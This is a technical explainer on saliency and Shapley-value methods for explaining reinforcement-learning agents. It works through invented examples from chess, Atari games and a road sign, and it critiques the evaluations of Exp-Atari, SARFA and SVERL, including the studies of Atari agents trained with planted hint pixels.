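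The formula still mixes the state value with the advantage, because the chosen action's Q-value contains both. Puri and colleagues illustrate this with a chess position in which Stockfish traps Black's queen and rook with a bishop move. Both object saliency and Exp-Atari highlight White's queen, which plays no part in the tactic, because removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays.

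Looking at only one action can also hide why the agent chose it. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man can go right, with a Q-value of 5, or left, where a ghost lowers the Q-value to 2. The table gives made-up but plausible Q-values after masking different objects. The last column shows how much the advantage of going right drops, where the advantage is the Q-value of going right minus the mean of the two Q-values.

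| Masked object | Q(right) | Q(left) | ½‖Δ*Q*‖² | Object saliency | Drop in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost on the left | 5.5 | 6 | 8.1 | −0.5 | 1.75 |
| Cherry on the right | 3.5 | 2 | 1.1 | +1.5 | 0.75 |
| Distant pellet | 4 | 1 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |

The agent goes right because of the ghost and would go left without it. Object saliency still gives the ghost the smallest absolute score of the three, because the ghost mainly affects the action the agent did not take. The Exp-Atari formula ranks the ghost first, but gives the pellet almost the same score as the cherry, although the pellet does not affect the choice.

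The drop in advantage gives sensible scores for all three objects, but it fails in another way when there are more actions. If masking an object raises the value of a third action that the agent still wouldn't take, the mean rises and the chosen action's advantage falls, even though the object had nothing to do with the choice.

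## SARFA: scoring a patch by its effect on one action

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA to ignore shifts that all actions share and shifts that mainly affect actions the agent did not take. They motivate it with the chess position in which Stockfish traps Black's queen and rook. White's bishop moves to b6 (written Bb6), attacking both the queen on c7 and the rook on a5. A white knight on a4 guards b6, so if Black takes the bishop, the knight recaptures.

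Removing that knight ruins Bb6 but affects White's other moves much less, so the knight should get a high score. White's queen matters about equally to all the moves, so it should get a low score. Removing Black's pawn on c6 leaves the Q-value of Bb6 unchanged but makes a different bishop move, Bb4, more attractive. Puri and colleagues argue that the pawn should get a low score too.

The specificity requirement rules out the queen, and the relevance requirement is meant to rule out the pawn, which could otherwise pass as specific. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* that removing the pawn lowers the *relative* Q-value of Bb6 only because the Q-value of Bb4 rises.

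### From Q-values to a score

The calculation starts from the Q-values of all the actions before and after the perturbation. The softmax turns the chosen action's Q-value into a share of a total:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

This is not the probability that the agent takes the action, because SARFA assumes an agent that always takes its best one. The share only expresses how the action's Q-value compares with the others. The first ingredient of the score is the amount by which the share falls:

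$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

A shift common to all actions gives a Δp of zero, because the softmax ignores it.

In chess, removing a piece can make some moves illegal, so a program has to recompute P(*s*,*â*) for each piece, using only the moves that remain legal. Computing it once over all legal moves would produce false scores. If three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, the best move's share is 0.67 among all three but 0.73 among the first two. If removing a piece made the third move illegal and changed nothing else, Δp would be −0.07 when it should be zero.

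The second ingredient measures how much the other actions change relative to each other. SARFA leaves out the chosen action and applies the softmax to the rest:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'\neq\hat a}e^{Q(s,a')}}\qquad\text{for } a\neq\hat a$$

It then compares these shares before and after the perturbation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

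$$D_{KL}=\sum_{a\neq\hat a}P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the shares stay the same and grows as they move apart. SARFA converts it into a similarity that runs from 1 (no change) down towards 0:

$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}$$

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ingredients:

$$S=\frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Puri and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it is low whenever either input is low. An ordinary average would give a score of 0.5 to a feature that changes nothing, since its K is 1.

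All of this is arithmetic on outputs the perturbation loop has already produced. If each rerun returns the Q-values of all the actions, the same reruns are enough to draw a separate map for every action. Puri and colleagues drew maps for the three best moves in one chess position, and the pawn on g7 stood out only in the map for Qd4, the queen move that protects it.

### The knight, the queen and the pawn in numbers

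Suppose White has only three moves. Bb6 has a Q-value of 2, Bb4 has 1 and a third move has 0. Their shares are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Without Bb6, the other two moves have shares of 0.731 and 0.269. The table gives invented Q-values after each piece is removed, which follow the pattern that Puri and colleagues describe. For Exp-Atari, the table uses Q-values in place of logits, as Huber and colleagues do for their DQN agents.

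| Removed piece | New Q-values | Exp-Atari formula | Object saliency | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1.125 | 1.5 | 0.358 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.406 | 0.855 | 0.55 |

Removing the knight lowers the share of Bb6 from 0.665 to 0.307. The other two moves keep their Q-values, so K is 1, and the score is 2 × 0.358 / 1.358 = 0.53.

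The queen's row shows what SARFA fixes. Removing the queen lowers all three Q-values by 1, and both older formulas give the queen a substantial score, while SARFA gives it exactly zero. In a real position, the drop would be less even. If removing the queen lowered the Q-value of Bb6 by 9 and those of the other two moves by 8.5 each, the queen would score 0.21. So when all the Q-values drop by a large amount, a small difference between the drops can still be visible on the map.

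The score in the pawn's row violates the relevance requirement. Removing the pawn raises the value of Bb4 from 1 to 3 and leaves the value of Bb6 unchanged, so the pawn should score low, but it scores highest of the three pieces. Its removal lowers the share of Bb6 to 0.259, a bigger drop than the knight caused. Among the two remaining moves, the share of Bb4 rises from 0.731 to 0.953. This gives a divergence of 0.170 and a K of 0.855, which is far too high to cancel the large Δp.

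### Why relevance has so little weight

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by K makes the reason easier to see:

$$S=\frac{2\,\Delta p}{1+\Delta p/K}$$

When Δp is much smaller than K, Δp/K is close to zero, so the score is close to 2Δp. Even for the pawn, where Δp is fairly large, K only lowers the score from 0.577 to 0.550. Halving the 0.577 score would take a divergence of 1 + 1/Δp, or about 3.5, but the divergence in this example can't exceed ln(1/0.269), or 1.31. It reaches that maximum when the remaining share goes entirely to the move that had the least of it, so K can't fall below 0.43.

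K has even less effect when the shifts are small. Suppose removing some other piece raises the value of the third move from 0 to 1. Bb6 remains the best move by a full point, so the piece had no influence on the choice. SARFA still gives the piece 0.16, the same score it would give without K. The drop in advantage had the same weakness.

K matters more when there are many alternatives. Suppose a position has 40 legal moves, the best with a Q-value of 5 and the rest with 0. If removing a piece raises one of the others to 6, the best move's share falls from 0.79 to 0.25. Among the other 39 moves, the raised move's share goes from 1/39 to 0.91, so the divergence is 3.1 and K is 0.25. The piece scores 0.34, compared with 0.70 for a piece that lowered the best move's share just as much without disturbing the other moves. This may be why Puri and colleagues' map for the Bb6 position leaves out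 the pawn on c6. An Atari agent chooses between 18 actions at most, and often far fewer, so K has less effect there.

With only two actions, K has no effect. Only one action remains after leaving out the chosen one, and its share is always 1, so K is always 1. The earlier Ms. Pac-Man example had two actions, with Q-values of 5 for going right and 2 for going left. SARFA gives 0.73 to the ghost on the left, 0.24 to the cherry on the right and 0 to the distant pellet. This order is sensible, but the ghost comes first only because K has no effect. Masking the ghost changes the value of going left by 4 and the value of going right by only 0.5, so a strict application of relevance would have lowered its score.

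This raises a doubt about the requirement itself. The ghost may not matter to someone asking what makes going right attractive, but it does matter to someone asking why the agent went right *rather than left*, because the agent would have gone left without it. Similarly, in the invented numbers, White would play Bb4 if the pawn on c6 were gone. Given what Puri and colleagues set out to do, the pawn's high score is a failure, but it would be a reasonable answer to why White preferred Bb6 to Bb4. You can't tell from S alone which question it answers, so it is worth saving Δp, K and the Q-values separately.

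### Negative scores

The formula can give scores outside the range of 0 to 1 that Puri and colleagues state. Suppose that removing a black piece that hinders Bb6 raises that move's Q-value from 2 to 3 and leaves the other two moves at 1 and 0. The share of Bb6 rises from 0.665 to 0.844, so Δp is −0.179. Because the other moves haven't changed, K is 1, and the score is −0.43.

A negative score marks a piece that counts against the move, but the harmonic mean only behaves well for positive numbers. As Δp approaches −K, the denominator approaches zero and the score goes to minus infinity. If Δp falls below −K, the numerator and denominator are both negative, and the score jumps to a large positive number even though removing the piece helped the move.

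The published formulas include no rule for negative Δp, so each implementation needs its own. The black piece example can be used to test any program, including the code that Puri and colleagues released. Given Q-values of 2, 1, 0 before the perturbation and 3, 1, 0 after, the program should return −0.43 if it uses the formula as printed, 0 if it discards negative shifts, and 0.30 if it uses the absolute value of Δp. Discarding negative shifts is probably the safest choice for a map of what supports the action, though the map will then omit obstacles. Using the absolute value shows supporters and obstacles in the same colour.

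Rescaling the finished map can also mislead. If a program stretches the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, −0.43 becomes black and the pawn's 0.55 becomes full brightness. The queen's score of 0 becomes 0.44, so an irrelevant piece appears at nearly half brightness.

### The scale of the Q-values

Multiplying every Q-value by a constant changes SARFA's scores, even though it doesn't change the ranking of the actions. The table shows the three chess scores recomputed with the Q-values from before and after the perturbation all multiplied by the same factor.

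| Factor | Knight | Queen | Pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 0 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.527 | 0 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0 | 1.000 |

Both the scores and their order depend on the factor. At one tenth of the original scale, the knight scores higher than the pawn. At ten times the scale, both score close to the maximum, so the map shows almost no difference between them.

The scale of the Q-values is often arbitrary. Huber and colleagues rescaled the game rewards so that the smallest was 1. If they had made it 10, the ideal Q-values would have been ten times as large and the best actions unchanged, but SARFA would have drawn different maps. Chess engines usually report their evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If the best move is one pawn better than the only alternative, its share is 0.73 when the evaluations are in pawns and almost exactly 1 when they are in centipawns.

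Small gaps cause the opposite problem. In the Seaquest agent mentioned earlier, the values of the best two of 18 actions differed by only 0.04 on average. If the other 16 actions are level with the second-best, the best action has a share of 0.058. If blurring a patch swapped the values of the top two, the agent would choose a different action, yet Δp would be only 0.002 and the score 0.005. The map could still be useful after brightening, because patches that shift all the values equally would score zero, but a fixed threshold such as 0.1 would remove everything.

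A user can address this by dividing the Q-values by a fixed number before the softmax, reporting that number, and redrawing the map with half and double that number. If two features swap ranks between any of the three maps, their order isn't reliable.

### Atari agents that output no Q-values

Puri and colleagues write that they assume access only to the agent's Q-values in all their experiments. For the Atari games, however, they used the agents that Greydanus and colleagues released. These agents output no Q-values, and Puri and colleagues do not explain what they used in place of Q(*s*,*a*). Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran SARFA on agents from the same release and also wrote SARFA's formula for a Q-network.

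The logits are the natural substitute. With logits, P(*s*,*â*) is the probability the policy gives the action, and Δp is the drop in that probability. The scale problem also mostly disappears, because multiplying the logits by ten would give a different policy. But the scores no longer measure expected reward, and the maps of a confident agent become faint. In the earlier example, where a blur lowers the top logit from 8 to 5, SARFA gives the patch a score of 0.05, while Exp-Atari gives it 4.5. Estimating real Q-values by trying out each action in the game would not help, because there is no blurred version of the game to continue from.

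In Atari's Pong, each movement has a duplicate among the six actions, and SARFA treats the duplicate of the chosen action as a different action. If we list each of the Q-values 2, 1 and 0 twice and lower both copies of the best action to 0.5, the score is 0.29, compared with 0.53 in the knight's row, where each value appears once. The agent's situation is the same, but half of the effect now counts as a change in "other" actions. A user can avoid this by merging the duplicates before scoring, either adding their probabilities if the agent outputs a policy or keeping the higher of the two Q-values if it is a DQN.

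SARFA also has no counterpart to Exp-Atari's red map. The critic outputs a single number, with no alternatives to compare it to, so finding what affects the state value still requires Exp-Atari's formula.

For the Atari comparison, Puri and colleagues used the frames that came with the Exp-Atari code and applied the same blur for both methods. SARFA's maps highlighted fewer regions, and Puri and colleagues describe the extra regions in the Exp-Atari maps as irrelevant to the action. The maps are evidence that the formulas behave differently on identical perturbations, but they don't establish that the extra regions were irrelevant to the network, because that judgement is based on what a person would expect to matter. The Go example has the same limit. Exp-Atari's formula highlighted almost every stone on the board and object saliency highlighted only a few, while SARFA highlighted a group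 of four white stones and the surrounding black stones that might help to capture it.

### Testing the ingredients on chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues also tested whether the score needs both Δp and K. They compared Δp alone, K alone, and the minimum, average, geometric mean and harmonic mean of the two on 100 chess puzzles in which strong players had marked the important pieces. The harmonic mean was best at separating those pieces from the rest, with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 1 means that every important piece outranks every unimportant one and 0.5 is chance.

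The area also stayed at 0.92 when Puri and colleagues removed one unimportant piece from each puzzle and redrew the maps, whether the piece was unimportant according to the players or to SARFA itself. Individual maps may have changed, but the constant overall figure suggests that unimportant pieces rarely disrupt the result.

It is instructive to run the same six versions on the three invented chess examples.

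| Version | Knight | Queen | Pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δp alone | 0.36 | 0 | 0.41 |
| K alone | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.36 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.53 | 0 | 0.55 |

K alone works poorly because it gives the maximum score to a piece that has no effect. The minimum of K and Δp equals Δp whenever Δp is smaller. The geometric mean is the only version that both ranks the pieces in the order Puri and colleagues want and gives the queen zero. A 1% change in either K or Δp affects it equally, whereas the harmonic mean responds mostly to the smaller of the two, which is usually Δp.

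The three made-up rows suggest that the best way to combine the ingredients depends on the number of actions and the scale of the Q-values, so a result from chess may not carry over to a game with four moves. They can't overturn a test on 100 puzzles, but that test measures agreement with human players rather than fidelity to what the engine computes.

### Pac-Man with little food left

Chen and colleagues' comparison of SARFA with occlusion is in effect a second test of K, although they don't present it that way. They scored occlusion by Δp, the drop in the action's softmax share, so the two methods differ only in whether they use K.

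Chen and colleagues ran their main test on a simplified Pac-Man with a grid of 20 × 11 tiles. The agent, a DQN with four moves, receives the positions of the walls, food and ghosts as grids of zeros and ones. For each pellet, they computed a score for all four directions and assigned the pellet to the direction with the highest score. They then added up the pellets assigned to each direction, giving nearby pellets more weight, and checked how often the direction with the highest total was the one the agent took. The two matched in 68% of frames with occlusion and 65% with SARFA. When they instead counted only pellets within a set distance, the figures were 66% for occlusion and 52% for SARFA.

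They repeated this with image-based agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout. Across five agents and two voting rules, occlusion did better in eight of ten comparisons, and SARFA's two wins were by a single percentage point. The results depend partly on the voting rule, so they don't test the maps alone. Still, adding K mostly made the scores worse here, whereas it had helped on the chess puzzles.

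In the example maps, the two methods assigned pellets to similar directions when there was plenty of food on the grid. They differed near the end of a game, when little food remained and SARFA began to assign nearby pellets to directions other than the one the agent took. Chen and colleagues suggest that K becomes dominant in these states, but say they don't know why the amount of food would affect it.

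The problem with negative Δp may explain this. Suppose two pellets remain, one to the west and one to the north, and the Q-values for west, north, east and south are 6, 4, 0 and 0, so the agent goes west. If we mask the western pellet, the northern one becomes the last on the grid, and eating it would win the game. The Q-values might then be 2, 6, 0 and 0.

For west, Δp is 0.86, K is 0.98 and the score is 0.92, as it should be. For north, masking the pellet *raises* the share from 0.12 to 0.98, so Δp is −0.86. K is 0.62, because the balance among the other three directions has changed as well. The top and bottom of the fraction are both negative, so the score for north is +4.4. The formula therefore assigns the western pellet to north, the direction favoured when the pellet is removed. Occlusion gives 0.86 for west and −0.86 for north, which correctly assigns the pellet to west.

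This would also account for the agreement earlier in the game. When dozens of pellets remain, masking one barely changes the Q-values, so Δp stays close to zero, K stays close to 1, and the denominator is positive. The Q-values in this example are invented, and the explanation only works if the program kept negative values of Δp, as Chen and colleagues' published formula would. Printing Δp and K for the misassigned pellets would show whether the explanation is correct. If Δp is below −K for the wrong directions, setting negative values to zero should remove the fault.

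## Features that matter only together, and effects beyond the current frame

Exp-Atari, object saliency and SARFA all perturb one feature and restore it before perturbing the next, so their scores are misleading when one feature's effect depends on another. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring such dependencies may produce incorrect maps, and they suggest perturbing several features at once in future work.

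Suppose two ghosts block the same corridor in Ms. Pac-Man, and either one is enough to keep the agent out. Masking either ghost alone leaves the other in place, so the network's output hardly changes and both ghosts score about zero, even though masking both would send the agent down the corridor. A better difference function can't fix this, because masking one ghost at a time produces almost no change to measure.

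A similar overlap can exist between the screen and the agent's memory. Greydanus and colleagues perturbed the current frame and the LSTM's memory separately. If the Pong agent can locate the ball from either one alone, both tests will make the ball's position look unimportant.

The opposite error occurs when an action depends on several features together. In Puri and colleagues' example of a queen sacrifice, Black's king has to capture the queen, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h5 because a bishop guards the escape square g6. Removing either the rook or the bishop makes the sacrifice fail, so each piece gets credit for the whole attack.

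### A road sign with two cues

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) quantifies this with a driving example. A sign at a junction shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and a self-driving vehicle turns right. If it can't read the sign, it picks a side at random. In one version, either cue alone makes the vehicle certain to turn right. The table adds an invented vehicle that needs both cues. The first three columns of numbers give the probability of turning right.

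| | Neither cue | One cue | Both cues | Drop when one cue is removed | Sum of the two drops | Shapley value of each cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue suffices | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both cues needed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

In both rows, the whole sign raises the probability by 0.5. The effects of removing one cue at a time add up to 0 in the top row and 1.0, twice the true amount, in the bottom row. The Shapley values in the last column add up to 0.5 in both.

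### How the Shapley value divides the credit

The Shapley value, published in 1953, is a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Each player's share is the amount by which the total rises when that player joins, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament of 100 members, in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. Any two parties form a majority, so the second party to join always creates it. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a 1/3 share of the voting power, despite C's few seats.

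The players can also be the features of a state. If either cue on the sign is enough, the arrow raises the probability by 0.5 when it joins first and by 0 when it joins second. If the vehicle needs both cues, the arrow raises it by 0 when it joins first and by 0.5 when it joins second. The arrow's average contribution is 0.25 in both cases.

For *n* features, let *v*(*C*) be the output when only the features in the set *C* are known, and let |*C*| be the size of that set. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

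$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\not\ni i}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every set *C* that leaves out *i*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *C* come before *i*. When *C* contains all the other features, the bracket is the drop from removing *i* alone. The perturbation loop therefore computes only this term of the sum, which has a weight of 1/*n*.

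Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets zero, and the shares in a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sums of the shares in the separate games.

The Shapley value also loses some information, since it is 0.25 in both rows of the table and so doesn't distinguish a backup cue from an essential one. The simple drop is 0 for the backup cue and 0.5 for the essential one, which tells us whether the vehicle could cope if someone painted over the distance. Both numbers are worth reporting.

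### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) used Shapley values to explain single predictions of classifiers. The popular software package SHAP later made this approach easy to apply, and researchers used it on agents that controlled traffic lights, managed power grids or docked ships. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) called these earlier uses "incorrect or incomplete" and proposed a new framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning).

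The 2025 version of SVERL separates three things one might want to explain. Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes a given action. The outcome is the return, or total future reward, the agent can expect. A prediction is an estimate of that return, such as the critic's V(*s*).

All three require a rule for what happens when some features are unknown. Exp-Atari's rule is to blur them. For behaviour, SVERL instead averages the policy over the states that the agent visits in normal play and that match the known features:

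$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

Here *s<sub>C</sub>* stands for the known features of the current state, and *p<sup>π</sup>*(*s′* | *s<sub>C</sub>*) is how often the agent is in state *s′* when those features have these values. The network never processes an unrealistic state.

Suppose the vehicle's route has two junctions. The sign at the first points right and shows 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. If we know only that the distance is 10 miles, only the first junction matches, so the probability of turning right is 1. If we know nothing, the probability is 0.5, the average over both junctions. The arrow and the distance each get 0.25.

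They would get the same scores if the vehicle ignored the distance, because it would still turn right at the first junction and left at the second, and SVERL uses only the vehicle's actions in the states it visits. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that this averaging can give credit to a feature the policy never uses. Filling in unknown features independently of the known ones would give an unused feature a score of zero, but the policy would then have to respond to impossible signs, such as an arrow to the right with a distance of 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer the original averaging because neural networks tend to use every input to some degree and responses to impossible states are hard to interpret.

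This is a drawback for anyone who wants to know what the network depends on. SVERL's behaviour scores measure how informative a feature is about the action, which is not quite the same thing. Changing the distance and rerunning the network would test this dependence more directly.

On the other hand, SVERL can give credit to empty squares, which methods that remove pieces can't do. Beechey and colleagues tested it on a small version of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, in which "empty" is a possible value for each position on the board. SVERL gave the empty bottom row most of the credit for the agent's first guess.

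### Why a drop in V is not a lost point

To explain outcomes, SVERL hides features from the agent whenever it is in the state being explained, lets it see everything in all other states, and computes the return the agent would collect.

Beechey and colleagues show in the 2023 paper why this differs from explaining V or Q. In a grid of four squares, two in each row, with the goal to the north, each step subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 10. The best move is north from every square, but the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top row.

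With no information about the agent's position, the average prediction is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not the column is known, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent goes north and collects 8 points whether or not it knows the row, so the row contributes nothing to the outcome.

Noughts and crosses has the opposite mismatch. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so the predicted return is zero in every state and every square gets a prediction score of zero. But if the opponent is about to complete a line, an agent that couldn't see the opponent's two marks might lose by failing to block the line, so those two squares get the highest outcome scores.

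The 2023 criticism of earlier work follows from this. V predicts the return of an agent that sees everything, so hiding a feature from V does not account for how the agent would act without it. Scores computed for the policy describe behaviour but only partly explain performance. In one gridworld state, the column contributed more than the row to the probability of the best action, yet both contributed equally to the return, because knowing the column also made the worst action more likely.

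Beechey and colleagues also point out that SHAP treats features as independent, and that averaging discrete actions makes no sense. If left is 0, stay is 1 and right is 2, the average of left and right is "stay". They are less critical in their 2025 paper, where they treat many of the earlier uses as special cases of SVERL. That seems fairer, at least for the value functions. The scores reasonably explained a prediction, but not the agent's behaviour or performance.

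Exp-Atari's blue map and SARFA explain the agent's behaviour, although SARFA works from predicted Q-values. Exp-Atari's red map and object saliency explain the agent's predictions. None of them measures outcomes, so the ball could still light up after Pong's kill shot, when the point was already decided.

Even a true outcome score might be close to zero for most Atari frames, because the agent can usually correct one bad decision on the next frame. The 2023 paper also defines a global version that hides a feature in every state. This is closer to what people usually mean when they say an agent needs to see the ball.

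### The cost of trying every combination

The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, and the 256 patches of an Exp-Atari map have about 10<sup>77</sup>, whereas Exp-Atari needs only 257 runs of the network. For every subset, SVERL also has to average over states. Beechey and colleagues say that Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 grid, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, is at the limit of exact calculation.

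*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, November 2025) introduced a faster method, FastSVERL. To explain behaviour, it trains a network to predict the agent's action probabilities from states with some features masked. Many states look the same once masked, so the network's best prediction is the average probabilities across those states, which SVERL requires. A second network then learns to output every feature's Shapley value in one pass.

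They compared the results with exact values in a tiny version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for outcome scores, the hardest of the three kinds to compute. Replacing the masked-state network with single sampled states halved the total training time for behaviour scores and improved accuracy.

In larger versions of Mastermind, with up to 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> states, training for behaviour scores still converged after roughly a million updates per network. Exact values can't feasibly be computed at that size, so Beechey and Şimşek could check that training converged but not that the scores were right. In a separate test on grids of varying size, the amount of training needed grew with the number of states and depended little on the number of features.

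The FastSVERL paper tests its method only on Mastermind and grid worlds, not on Atari or any other image input. It notes that in high-dimensional problems, an agent's stored experience covers only a sparse sample of the possible states. If we fix even a few hundred pixels around moving objects in an Atari frame, perhaps only the original frame will match them. The average over matching frames is then the original output, as if nothing were hidden. A model that generates plausible frames from the known pixels could help, but someone would have to train and check it.

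*ReShap* (2026) adapts SVERL's averaging over matching states to high-dimensional problems with many actions. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) instead trained a decision tree to imitate a Rainbow (improved DQN) Atari agent and computed exact Shapley values for the tree, which is much faster than computing them for a network. These values explain the agent only to the extent that the tree imitates it.

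### Combining objects instead of pixels

Exp-Atari and SARFA take little compute by comparison, and they need no training and no model of which features occur together. Beechey and colleagues object that such methods lack the guarantees of Shapley values, and that some attribution methods give different scores to models with identical outputs. The second objection generally doesn't apply to perturbation methods, which use only outputs, except when two networks agree on every real frame but respond differently to blurred ones.

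Shapley scores also need interpretation. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the scores of two features in a taxi game and gave a plausible explanation for the swapped values. They corrected the error in 2025.

Grouping pixels into objects is a practical compromise for Atari. Beechey and colleagues suggest grouping features when there are thousands, as in vision. With ten objects on the screen, masking every combination takes 1,024 runs, about four times as many as one Exp-Atari map. These runs are enough to compute exact Shapley values, if painting over an object is an acceptable way to make it "unknown".

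The same runs also show which objects interact. For any pair, the interaction is the drop in the chosen action's advantage when both are masked, minus the sum of the two separate drops. A positive result suggests that the objects are redundant, like the two ghosts, and a negative one suggests that the agent needs both. Exp-Atari's squared score is unsuitable for this because squaring can create the appearance of an interaction. If two unrelated patches each shift the same logit by 1, they score 0.5 each when perturbed separately and 2 when perturbed together.

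Masking at most two objects at a time would take only 56 runs for ten objects, but it can miss larger groups. If three ghosts are in the corridor and any one of them is enough to block it, masking two changes nothing.

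## What the maps have shown: planted cues, training runs and human users

Despite these faults, a map can be useful if it leads people to the right conclusion about an agent. The best way to test this is to map an agent whose habits the researchers already know. Greydanus and colleagues built such agents by planting a cue in the game.

### Agents that could copy the answer

"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame to show which action a strong "expert" agent preferred. The position of the bright pixel indicated the action, so an agent could play well just by reading the hint. "Overfit" agents learned to imitate the expert from these frames. "Control" agents were trained in the same way but with random hints, so they had to learn from the game itself.

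Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the Exp-Atari maps differed clearly in all three games they tried.

This is the strongest evidence in their paper because they knew in advance what a correct map should look like. With their other maps, a reader can only judge whether the highlighted region seems sensible. The control agents also rule out the possibility that the method merely highlights bright spots and edges. Both kinds of agent received bright pixels in the same place, so blurring changed the frames by similar amounts, and such a method would have marked the hints for both.

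Greydanus and colleagues inferred from the training that the overfit agents relied on the hints, but they don't report scrambling the hints during play to see whether the score collapsed. This test would also have shown how much the agents still used the ball, which the maps highlighted alongside the hints in some frames.

It was also an easy case, because the hint contained the whole answer, sat apart from the game's objects, and encoded the action in the position of a bright pixel, which is information that a blur destroys. The maps might have missed a hint stored in the brightness of a large uniform block, or one repeated in two corners.

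Greydanus and colleagues judged the difference by eye and reported no measure of it, such as the share of the total score that fell on the hints. They also reported no results for the same agents' gradient maps, which might have passed the test too.

### What 31 students concluded

Greydanus and colleagues then tested whether non-experts could use the maps. They showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, they asked the students which agent had the more robust strategy.

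| Answer | Plain video | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. Those who changed their minds generally explained that the first agent was attending to "the green dots".

The same students saw the plain videos first, so there was no separate control group. Some might have changed their answers simply because they watched a video twice, or because being asked again suggested their first answer was wrong. Testing a second group that watched the plain videos twice would have measured this effect.

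Greydanus and colleagues don't report a significance test, and the published percentages aren't enough to run one. If seven students switched to the control agent and none switched away from it, an exact test gives *p* = 0.016. If nine switched to it and two switched away, the net gain is the same but *p* is 0.065.

The students also named the main visual information each agent used. For the overfit agent, 67.7% named the ball without maps, and the same share named the hint pixels with maps. So most students could read the map, but fewer drew the right conclusion about robustness, since 13 of the 31 still didn't pick the control agent.

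For the control agent, the share of people naming the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. Greydanus and colleagues think this is because the maps showed the agent also tracking the paddle and bricks.

### Debugging agents that play badly

The planted cue was a fault the researchers had created. They also used the maps to look for unknown faults in agents that never reached human level.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of several partly trained agents highlighted corridors but neither the ghosts nor Pac-Man. Eating dots changes how a corridor looks, so these agents seemed to be using the corridors to locate Pac-Man. The maps led Greydanus and colleagues to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it. They concluded that the rewards were too sparse for the agent to learn that being caught is bad.

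In Frostbite, where the player jumps between floating platforms, the map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen instead of the platform the agent needed to land on. In Enduro, it highlighted distant mountains instead of the car ahead.

Anyone reading the reward function for Ms. Pac-Man could find the missing penalty, so Greydanus and colleagues overstate the case when they write that these flaws would be "difficult or impossible" to understand without the maps. The map only prompted someone to look. They also didn't test the diagnosis by adding a penalty and retraining the agent. And a network that responds to ghosts can still produce a map where they are dark. If two ghosts block the same corridor, for example, blurring one may barely change the network's output because the other still blocks the way.

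### Maps across a training run

Greydanus and colleagues also made maps for copies of their agents saved every ten million frames during training, using frames from games that fully trained agents had played. Early maps for Breakout and Space Invaders had no clear focus. Half-trained Space Invaders agents attended to the shield in front of their ship and seemed to fire without aiming, while later ones aimed at particular targets, including the high-value ship at the top of the screen. In Pong, the focus shifted slightly towards the ball as training went on.

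Using the same frames throughout is a good choice because changes in the map then come from the network, not the game. Brightness is harder to compare. An untrained network probably gives all actions similar logits whatever is on the screen, so its raw scores would be tiny, and its map could look black or diffuse depending on how the program rescales it.

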